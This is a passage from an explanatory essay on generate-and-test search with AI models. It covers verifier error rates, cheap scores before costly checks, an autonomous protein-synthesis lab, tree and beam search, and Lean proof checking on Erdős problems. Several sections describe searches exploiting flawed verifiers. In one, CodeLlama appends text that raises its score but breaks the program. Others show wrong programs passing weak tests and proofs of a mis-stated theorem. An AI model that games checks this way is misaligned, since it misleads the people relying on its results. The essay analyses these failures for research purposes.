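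Cunningham calls his models "very hasty", and this one leaves out much of what makes a problem unfamiliar. It assumes that the searcher knows the odds in advance and learns nothing about the next candidate from a bad one. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the contents of the boxes are related and she has to learn the odds from past examples, the number of examples she needs even to come close to the best strategy can grow exponentially with the number of boxes. The uniform example shows how the effort each check takes interacts with the number of candidates, but its figures aren't estimates for any real task.

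### A cheap score before a costly check

An employer reads a CV before paying for an applicant's flight to an interview. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a similar version of the box problem, where opening a box takes several stages, each with its own fee, and the searcher can give up on the box after any stage. The best strategy is still to work on the box with the highest reservation value, recalculated at each stage.

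Dughmi and colleagues study a case with two stages, in which a reward model scores candidates and then a verifier checks them. Suppose it costs $1 to generate and score a candidate and $100 to check one, and that 1% of candidates are right. If the searcher checks every candidate, the expected cost of finding a right one is $101/0.01, or $10,100. Now suppose the searcher checks only the 5% with the highest scores, and that these include 80% of the right ones. Each new candidate costs $1 plus a 5% chance of a $100 check, or $6 on average, and has a 0.8% chance of being right and reaching the verifier. The expected cost falls to $6/0.008, or $750. Filtering by score discards a fifth of the right candidates but cuts the expected cost by more than 90%. If a check cost only $1, the same filter would cut the expected cost by about a third, from $200 to $131.

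Dughmi and colleagues prove that a searcher who knows how often each score goes with a right answer can do no better than to check each candidate whose chance of passing is above a break-even level and discard the rest. In the example, the break-even level is about 13%. Candidates in the top 5% have a 16% chance of being right, so they are worth checking at $100 each, while the others have a chance of about 0.2%.

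In practice she doesn't know these odds, so the paper's algorithm for dividing the budget, ADAP, uses only the ranking. It starts with a small budget, draws a batch of candidates, scores them and puts them in a pool. The verifier checks the highest-scoring ones. If none passes, ADAP roughly doubles the budget, draws a larger batch and allows more checks. Rejected candidates leave the pool, and unchecked ones stay and are ranked with the new batch. Because the budget keeps doubling, the earlier rounds together use about as much budget as the latest one, so starting too small wastes little.

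As long as higher scores never mean worse odds, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of a searcher who knows the odds. That factor is large, but the guarantee is useful because the factor stays the same however hard the problem is and however much a check costs. ADAP did much better in the experiments, where it cost about three times as much in mathematics, and about four times as much in programming, as the cheapest schedule chosen for each trial in hindsight.

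The accuracy of the reward model's scores affected how many candidates ADAP checked. Given one right and one wrong program for the same problem, the reward model scored the right one higher 86.5% of the time on average. In mathematics it did so only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ADAP checked 61 of every 140 programs it generated (44%), but 155 of every 274 mathematics answers (57%). Its advantage in programming also grew as checks became more costly. The best fixed schedule cost 3.3 times as much as ADAP when a check cost the same as generating a candidate, and 6.7 times as much when a check cost thirty times as much as a candidate.

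These prices were assumptions, however. The mathematics "verifier" compared each answer with the published one, which takes almost no computing. The experiments therefore show how to ration a costly check, but they don't show that a cheap score will be informative in fields where checks really are costly.

### Delay and batches

Checks can differ widely in price. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists laboratory tests that a program can order without a human filling in a form. The table compares the prices of a few of these tests with the machine time that Dughmi and colleagues estimated for their programming experiment.

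| Check | Cost | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score for one program | about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor | under a second | Dughmi and colleagues |
| One program against a full set of hidden tests | 20–30 seconds on an ordinary processor | about half a minute | Dughmi and colleagues |
| Whether a protein forms in a cell-free mixture | $39 per sample | up to 10 days | Ginkgo Cloud Lab |
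| Whether a protein forms in living bacteria | $79 per sample | up to 3 weeks | Ginkgo Cloud Lab |
| One protein under 24 different conditions | $199 per sample | up to 11 days | Ginkgo Cloud Lab |

Even unit tests take some time to run. Generating each program took less than one second of GPU time, and testing it took many times longer, although on cheaper hardware. The gap between the software rows and the laboratory rows is still large, since ten days is nearly 30,000 times as long as half a minute. Clinical trials take years, so they would be far below the last row.

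Running checks at the same time can make up for a long delay, but the delay still limits how many times a searcher can learn from the results. Three thousand $39 tests would take up to 82 years one after another, or up to ten days if the laboratory had room to run them all at once. They would cost $117,000 either way. But in a single batch, the searcher has to choose all 3,000 candidates before seeing any results. If she wants to revise her ideas ten times along the way, she has to wait for ten batches, which could take up to 100 days.

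Some checks also have a set-up cost. Ginkgo Cloud Lab charges $799 to develop a method for detecting a particular molecule, then $44 per sample to run the test. Testing one sample would cost $843, while testing a hundred would cost about $52 each. A verifier that looks too expensive for a single candidate may therefore be cheap per candidate in a search that tests many.

### Starting again from the same place

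In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that people pay too much attention to whether results can be checked. He says a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can restart from the same point. For example, a thousand AI agents can work on the same missing feature in a thousand identical copies of a program.

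Patel's example of a domain that fails this test is computer use, in which an AI operates ordinary websites and applications. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy is easy, yet he writes that progress has been much slower than in coding and mathematics. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. AI companies can build copies of popular websites to practise on, but this still takes a lot of human work.

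The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Patel gives no measurements of progress in computer use and mentions other possible causes. Early training includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video fills about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). He also expects rapid progress once AI systems can build accurate copies of websites on their own. If he is right, computer use lacks cheap practice only because copies are expensive to build, much as ARC Prize said of verifiers in general.

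His argument is also about training, where repetition matters because models learn so little from each attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model training on machine-checkable tasks may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single bit of information about whether it succeeded. A loop with fixed weights does no training, so this reason for repetition doesn't apply.

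Such a loop still needs to be able to start again, for a different reason. The formula (g + v)/p assumes that a failed attempt leaves the problem as it was. Suppose instead that each failure has a probability d of ruining the whole undertaking, as when a clumsy email makes a supplier break off negotiations. Each attempt then ends the search in success with probability p or in ruin with probability (1 − p)d, so the chance of ever succeeding is

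p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p and d are both 10%, this is about 53%. If p drops to 1% and d stays the same, it is about 9%. More attempts can't raise these figures, even if every check is free and instant. For such problems, improving the generator or making failures less damaging helps more than a cheaper verifier.

A searcher can sometimes get round this by trying things in a copy of the situation and acting only once in the real one. A programmer, for example, runs her drafts against a test suite so that bad ones don't reach her customers. How well this works depends on how closely the copy matches reality, and some situations are very hard to copy. Patel's examples include building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. Even after a victory, nobody can rerun the election with one speech changed to find out whether that speech mattered.

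### A laboratory loop

Biology experiments are slow, but they are often easy to repeat in large numbers. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to a robotic laboratory to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-open cells, rather than in living cells.

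GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. This first check cost almost nothing. GPT-5 wrote twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some would fail the check. The robots mixed the recipes that passed in plates with 384 small wells, usually 78 recipes to a plate with four copies of each. After about 20 hours, a machine measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next round.

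In six rounds over six months, Smith and colleagues tested 29,527 recipes designed by the model. Each test took 20 hours, so running them one at a time would have taken 67 years. The largest round covered 7,809 recipes. At the price of the best recipe published before the project, the ingredients for one well cost about three cents, not counting the plates and the robots. Each check was slow, but its ingredients were cheap, the laboratory could run thousands at once, and a failed recipe spoiled only its own well. The case therefore supports a narrower version of premise 3, in which a search can tolerate a long delay if it can run enough checks together and doesn't need many rounds.

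The best new recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published one, and produced 27% more protein per litre. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the search, because people changed several other things after the third round. They switched to a different DNA template, improved the way they prepared the cell contents, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, and any of these changes could have contributed. Staff also had to make the verifier more consistent. Copies of the same recipe in early plates often varied by more than 40%, and adjusting the chemical stocks brought the typical variation down to 17%.

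OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. Smith and colleagues did try one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, and six formed in amounts visible with a standard laboratory stain.

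The project also tested whether a language model could provide the cheap score that two-stage checking needs. In the first three rounds, a second model acted as a senior scientist and graded each design before the laboratory ran it. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the grades helped. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without grades.

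The glowing plates stood in for a slower test in 2-millilitre tubes, which is where the $422 figure comes from. The tubes let in more oxygen and usually yield more protein, but people had to fill them by hand, so the laboratory screened thousands of recipes on plates and tried only some of the best in tubes. Of the six recipes that Smith and colleagues list as their top performers, the one with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield on the 384-well plates. Keeping only the recipe with the highest plate yield would have meant choosing one that cost $466 per gram in tubes. Six recipes are too few to show how often plate results are misleading, and some of the plate measurements varied widely.

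## How errors in the verifier limit the search

The laboratory's plates sometimes favoured the wrong recipe, and most cheap verifiers share that fault to some degree. According to premise 2, a search is only as useful to its user as the verifier's verdicts are. The search's reliability also depends on how many of the candidates are right to begin with. With a verifier that is right 95% of the time, a search ends with a wrong answer about 5% of the time if half the candidates are right, but about five times in six if only one in a hundred is. Drawing more candidates does not change these rates.

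### Why success levels off

For a loop working on a single problem, let p be the chance that a candidate is right, τ the verifier's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. The chance that a draw is both right and accepted is therefore

a = τp,

and the chance that the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, is

s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose the searcher takes the first candidate that passes. She succeeds on the first draw with probability a. To succeed on the second draw, she needs the verifier to reject the first candidate, which has probability 1 − s, and then to accept a right one, so the probability is (1 − s)a. For the third draw it is (1 − s)²a, and so on. Adding up N draws gives

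S(N) = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

This is the success formula from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used earlier to find the precision ceiling, a/s, for the calendar tests. The other factor, 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N draws. As N grows, this factor approaches 1, so success levels off at a/s.

The paper proves the formula for a searcher who draws all N candidates and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time, so picking at random from the accepted candidates is the same as taking the first of them to arrive. This searcher therefore does no better than the one who stops at the first acceptance. In simulations based on programming contest problems, stopping early succeeded about as often and used 5–25% less of the budget.

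The proof assumes that the draws are independent once the problem is fixed. A model that keeps writing the same wrong program breaks this assumption, and the paper doesn't account for that case.

### One right candidate in a hundred

If p = 1%, τ = 95% and f = 5%, then out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts 95 of the right ones and 495 of the wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted candidates are right, so the ceiling is about 16%. If f is one in 10,000 instead, the verifier accepts about one wrong candidate along with the 95 right ones, and the ceiling is about 99%.

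| Candidates drawn | Coverage | Success if f = 5% | Success if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% | 61% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16% | 99% |

With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is right, but the searcher with the 5% verifier succeeds only 16% of the time. In almost all of the other cases, she ends up with a wrong candidate that passed the verifier.

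The lenient verifier also ends the search too early. It accepts one candidate in 17 on average, but only one candidate in 100 is correct. The stricter verifier first accepts a candidate after about 104 draws.

The two verifiers look similar at ten candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of draws and f is the false-acceptance rate. With f = 0.01% and 100 draws, that is at most one percentage point. A loop tested on a handful of drafts may therefore show few signs of the ceiling it will hit with thousands.

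### Harder problems need stricter verifiers

Most accepted candidates are right only if a is greater than f(1 − p). Substituting τp for a and rearranging gives

f/τ < p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that a candidate is correct before anyone checks it. Passing the check multiplies those odds by τ/f. The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test produces more false positives than true positives if hardly anyone is ill.

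If half of all candidates are right, an accepted candidate is more likely to be right than wrong as long as the verifier accepts right candidates more often than wrong ones. When right candidates are rarer, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, f, has to be much lower. If the verifier accepts 95% of right candidates (τ = 95%), f has to be below about 1% when one candidate in 100 is right, and below about 0.1% when one in 1,000 is right. Those limits only bring the odds to even. For nine out of ten accepted candidates to be right when one in 100 is right, f can be no higher than about 0.1%.

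This makes premises 2 and 3 harder to satisfy together, because the problems that need many cheap checks also need very reliable ones.

Combining checks can catch more wrong candidates. If three independent tests each let through 5% of wrong candidates, only one in 8,000 passes all three. But tests written by the same person tend to miss the same cases, as when the programmer who didn't think of back-to-back meetings left them out of all eight of her tests.

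Repeating a noisy check and taking the majority verdict can even lower the ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of candidates are right, and the verifier always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are plausible and have a 75% chance of passing each check, while the rest have a 5% chance. With a single check, 56% of accepted candidates are right. With a majority vote over many checks, only 50% are right, because the plausible wrong candidates nearly always pass. Repetition lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of right ones.

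### What false rejections cost

If f is zero, the search takes 1/(τp) draws on average, and false rejections only add draws, as Christiano implied in his answer to Wentworth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about proof checkers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024).

When f is above zero, false rejections lower the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the ratio f/τ. If f is small, this effect is small, and false rejections still mainly add draws. For example, if p = 1% and f = 0.01%, as before, and τ drops from 95% to 9.5%, the ceiling falls from 99% to 91%, while the average number of draws needed to get the first acceptance rises from 104 to about 950.

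So making a lenient verifier stricter often helps, even if it then rejects more correct candidates. Suppose the verifier with f = 5% is made strict enough to accept half as many correct candidates and a tenth as many wrong ones. The ceiling then rises from 16% to 49%.

A search with only one attempt can't recover from a false rejection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examines an AI agent's repairs to real software, which a language model then accepted or rejected. With one repair per bug, this filter cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs when there were no others to use.

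Extra draws are also useless on a problem if the verifier rejects every right answer to it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often accept only some of the valid answers. If the generator writes its answers in a form that the checker doesn't accept, τ is zero for that problem. Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether this arises in practice, but they found a similar case while preparing their data. On 28 short programming problems, a long test suite rejected every program that had passed a shorter one, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in the long suite's code for comparing large numbers.

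### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

The formula needs a value for f, and measuring f requires comparing the search's verdicts with a better check, because the verdicts alone aren't enough to determine it.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often programs that pass a verifier are correct, using two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which they used as the verifier. To judge whether a program was correct, they used much longer test suites that other researchers had later written for the same problems. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The precision ceiling is the share of programs passing the original tests that also passed the longer suite. They describe it as the accuracy a model could reach with an infinite computing budget.

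Weaker models had lower ceilings, and some of those ceilings were below the accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, on a single attempt. In symbols, the condition is

P_strong(right) > P_weak(right | passes the tests).

Where it holds, a weak model can draw candidates for ever and still do worse on average than one attempt by the strong model.

The wrong programs that passed were often nearly right. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests included no decimals. Another program failed on an empty list. A third was correct but too slow for the larger inputs in the long suite. Programs that passed only the original tests also conformed less well to instructions about naming, comments and line length than correct programs did.

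The harm was concentrated in problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found a similar pattern after running about 80,000 programs for a harder set of contest problems. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most of those problems, but many on a few.

Averages can therefore mislead here, as they did with coverage. If p is 1% on every problem, and f is 5% on half of the problems and zero on the rest, the ceiling is 16% on the first half and 100% on the second, for an average of 58%. Putting the average f of 2.5% into the formula gives only 28%.

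These results are relevant to Brown and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's model fixed more real bugs with many attempts per bug than the best single-attempt system did. They used each project's tests both to select repairs and to score them, so a wrong repair that passed counted as a success. Their experiment therefore couldn't have revealed any precision ceiling.

The models in Stroebl and colleagues' study are old. They include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Vicuna-7B, and we can infer little about current systems from how these rank on short exercises. The inequality applies to any pair of models, but someone has to measure both sides again for each new pair or set of tests.

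### When a false acceptance does harm

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program, especially if the bug lets an attacker in. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passed the verifier a value of −C, and a search that returned nothing a value of 0. They then put each problem's 200 programs in 1,000 random orders and calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts. With C = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. The calculation ignored the expense of computing, so the limit came entirely from the harm done by wrong programs.

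The best number of attempts is small but not zero only because the searcher doesn't know whether a given problem is worth attempting. If she knew the odds, every attempt on that problem would have the same expected value. When τp is greater than C × f(1 − p), that value is positive and she should continue until something passes. Otherwise, she shouldn't start.

In Stroebl and colleagues' theoretical model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, so the first attempt has a 56% chance of passing with a correct program and an 11% chance of passing with an incorrect one.

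If the tests reject the first attempt, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The second attempt then has a 26% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 19% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. For the third attempt, these chances are 15% and 21%. The searcher should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, stop after one if it does four times as much harm, and not start at all if it does ten times as much.

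The effect varied between real models for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For Code Llama it rose slowly, so the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. They also didn't measure C for any real use of software, so the limit of five attempts depends on an assumed value.

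### Stronger models and more convincing mistakes

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses the same HumanEval programs and appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Across 17 models, the original tests accepted a larger share of the stronger models' wrong programs. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the models by this rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The trend was the same on MBPP.

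The two papers use "false positive" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measures f, the share of wrong programs that pass.

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The weak model gets 100 right, and the tests also pass 1.5% of its 900 wrong programs, or about 14, so about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model gets 900 right, and the tests pass 31% of its 100 wrong programs, or 31, so about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's accepted programs are wrong less often because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each mistake is about twenty times as likely to pass.

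A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. A program that crashes on every input fails any test, but one that mishandles only empty lists passes unless a test includes an empty list.

So f depends on the generator as well as the test suite, and anyone who switches to a better generator needs to measure it again. If the verifier gives scores, they can raise the pass mark to suit the new generator, but if it only passes or fails programs, they would have to write more tests.

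The higher f matters most on problems that the strong model rarely solves. Suppose both models solve a harder problem once in 100 attempts, and f is still 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one. The ceiling is then 40% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. This is only an illustration, since the 31% comes from short exercises and could be quite different on problems that GPT-4o rarely solves. But people tend to give better models harder problems. If p stays low as a result while f rises, the old tests will become less and less adequate.

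### Picking the highest score

Many loops have no pass mark and return the candidate with the highest score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, as the number of candidates grows, the success rate of these loops approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible scores. This limit can be higher or lower than the ordinary precision ceiling.

Suppose 1% of candidates are right, and the verifier scores each of them 90 out of 100. Nearly all wrong candidates score lower, but one candidate in 10,000 is wrong and scores 100. A search that picks the highest-scoring candidate succeeds 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 90% of the time with 1,000. The success rate drops to 37% with 10,000 candidates and to practically zero with 100,000, because a wrong candidate with a perfect score almost always turns up in a search that large.

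Drawing more candidates can reduce the chance of success in a loop that picks the highest score, even if the generator does not target the verifier's errors, but never in a pass-or-fail loop that follows the success formula. Small searches may end before this happens. In the software repair data, with two to 16 attempts per bug, picking the highest-scoring repair worked better than using any of the pass marks in the comparison.

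### Checking unfinished work

Simon's burglar saved a vast number of trials because each dial clicked at its correct setting. If each click were right only nine times in ten, he would get all ten dials right just 35% of the time, but he would know when he had failed because the safe would stay shut. A search that also relies on fallible scores for its final choice has no comparable way to detect a wrong answer.

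Tree search is the standard way to use feedback on partial solutions with a language model. The program extends a partial solution in several ways, scores the extensions, and continues from the most promising one. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate the scores have to be before this is worthwhile. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for grade-school mathematics problems. The paper compared tree search with re-ranking, which writes several complete answers and takes the one with the highest score, and iterative correction, which rewrites the best answer for up to ten rounds.

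Chen and colleagues controlled the verifier's accuracy by taking scores based on the known answers and reversing some at random. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when at most 80% of the scores were correct. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to overtake them. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until every score was correct. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as either of the others.

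Even with perfect scores from the verifier, tree search and iterative correction did only modestly better than re-ranking. On one set of database questions, they each answered 76% correctly, compared with 71% for re-ranking. When Chen and colleagues used real language models as verifiers, neither method beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin.

Errors in the verifier can lead a search loop away from a right answer. On 37 database questions, re-ranking was right and iterative correction was wrong. In 15 of these cases, iterative correction had already found the right query, then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. On the mathematics problems, CodeLlama often responded to a request to fix a program by copying it and adding an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the score, but the result would no longer run. Accuracy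 fell to 10%, compared with 39% for a single answer with no search.

Chen and colleagues removed much of this problem with a reliable check that took little compute, giving a score of zero to anything that wouldn't run. Accuracy with iterative correction then recovered to 42%. On the harder set of database questions, CodeLlama scored a right query above a wrong one 79% of the time with this check, up from 49% without it.

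These models are now old too, and the 90% threshold comes from one generator and two kinds of task, so other searches may need more or less accuracy. The recent survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Wei of the verifier's law) still recommends tree search mainly for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a checker can reliably judge the finished answer. It reports typical gains of 10–40% on these tasks over a single answer from the model, but simply drawing more answers would also improve on that baseline.

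In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling. In beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, a trained verifier ranks them, and only the best continue. They had both methods produce the same number of complete solutions and measured how often each method produced at least one correct solution.

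Beam search was ahead when each method produced one complete solution, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. With 32 solutions each, it was behind in every case, by about 5 to 10 points on grade-school problems and 20 to 30 on competition problems, even though it generated more text by writing eight continuations for each partial solution it kept.

Yu and colleagues traced 77–89% of the failed searches they analysed to the verifier, which had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer by ranking it too low. On the competition problems, choosing partial solutions almost at random kept a viable one more often than following the verifier's ranking did. Plain sampling never discards a partial solution, so it avoids this error.

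The losses grew with difficulty. One of the two verifiers estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a right answer. With 32 solutions, beam search using this verifier trailed plain sampling by 3 points on the easiest competition problems and by 24 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest problems out of the training of both the generator and the verifier, the gap widened to 33 points. This weakens the case for adaptive search, which is supposed to help with unfamiliar problems.

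The generators and verifiers had only about 7 billion weights each, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger verifiers would do better. Their measure also favours plain sampling, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. Someone who needs one answer would still have to find the right one among them, though in formal proof a proof checker can do that.

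## Proof checkers, unit tests and numerical scores in practice

Unit tests and numerical scores can identify a successful candidate almost as conveniently as a proof checker can, and most of the well-known successes of automated search depend on one of these three verifiers. But each has a specification gap, meaning that it can accept a candidate that doesn't do what was intended, and a long search has many chances to find one.

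### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems by one of a fixed set of rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, must supply a number whose double is the sum. If the two numbers are m + m and n + n, that number is m + n, and the kernel checks that doubling it gives the sum.

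Proofs written by AI systems need extra precautions, because a file can pass a careless check without proving the intended theorem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the theorem and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that theorem, leaves the underlying definitions unchanged, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes when the kernel replays the whole proof. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which it runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but expects them to cause false acceptances only very rarely.

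A proof checker's false acceptance rate, measured against the formal statement, is close to zero, as it has to be for problems where correct candidates are extremely rare.

A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a conjecture is false. But the searcher can also look for a proof of its negation, so a false conjecture can still be settled by a proof that Lean can check. The exception is a conjecture that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

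### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first famous demonstration of what this kind of checking allows. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, AlphaProof has a "formalizer" network that translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean and a "solver" network that proposes proof steps. The solver's input is the current goal and the facts proved so far, and its reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for board games.

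At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest one. But it is an awkward example for the claim about fixed components, because its weights could change during the search. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof can generate many variants of a difficult problem and train on them along with the original. This is possible because Lean can check answers to problems that nobody has solved before, but it means that some of the adaptation happens in the generator.

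The same lectures credit Lean with completely eliminating specious reasoning. That is fair for proofs of the formal statement, but Lean can't check whether the statement matches the original problem. At the olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the formalizer could not introduce errors that would have made the solutions useless. Its errors mattered much less in training, where the solver could learn even from a mistranslated problem.

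### Sixty-eight open problems

The most careful test of proof search on open problems comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It used problems posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then unsolved, looking for the most interesting and apparently hardest. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

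One attempt was itself a long generate-and-test loop in which the model could write Lean code, run it, read the error messages, do calculations and consult an offline library of mathematics papers until it succeeded or hit a limit. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. This is the cost of solving some problem or other on such a list. Their less systematic further attempts with Astra, which had larger budgets and varied set-ups, suggest that $10,000 won't necessarily buy the solution to a particular problem. The table combines these attempts with the original run.

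| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could solve problems 74 and 126 every time, so repeated attempts gained nothing there. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five on each, and solved none of them. If each attempt had had even a 2% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would have been only about 3%. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or more than $44,000 each.

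Every success on the three problems in between (1, 548 and 571) cost more than $300. So although these problems seem worth retrying, the experiments don't show whether several $300 attempts would have done as well as one longer attempt.

Checking took a trivial share of the effort, but writing a proof that Lean could check may have taken a large share. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. In the cost formula (g + v)/p, Lean makes v tiny but can make g enormous. A model might also find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it, and the benchmark would record a failure.

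According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. OpenAI used a different model and did not work within Epoch AI's budget, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

One of Bloom's 68 problems, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, shows how easily a translation can go wrong. It claims that for every whole number n above 2, there are whole numbers x < y < z with

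4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone states the problem in Lean with whole-number division, which rounds down. Whenever n is above 4, 4/n is then zero, and the denominators 2, 3 and 4 make the other side zero too. The remaining cases, n = 3 and n = 4, work with 1, 2 and 3. The kernel would be right to accept this short proof, but the original problem would still be unsolved.

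Careful translators would use fractions, but they still make other mistakes. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open and solved problems in Lean. Epoch AI took 50 of its own 68 statements from this collection. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, reports 291 corrections to statements that didn't capture the intended problem. Some errors arose in translation. In other cases, the original text left out a condition its readers would have assumed, or the source itself was wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of corrections at 511 by 2 October.

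That dataset better measures how much human review misses. Its creators translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes and confirmed errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven more cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has found further errors since the release, though it is recent.

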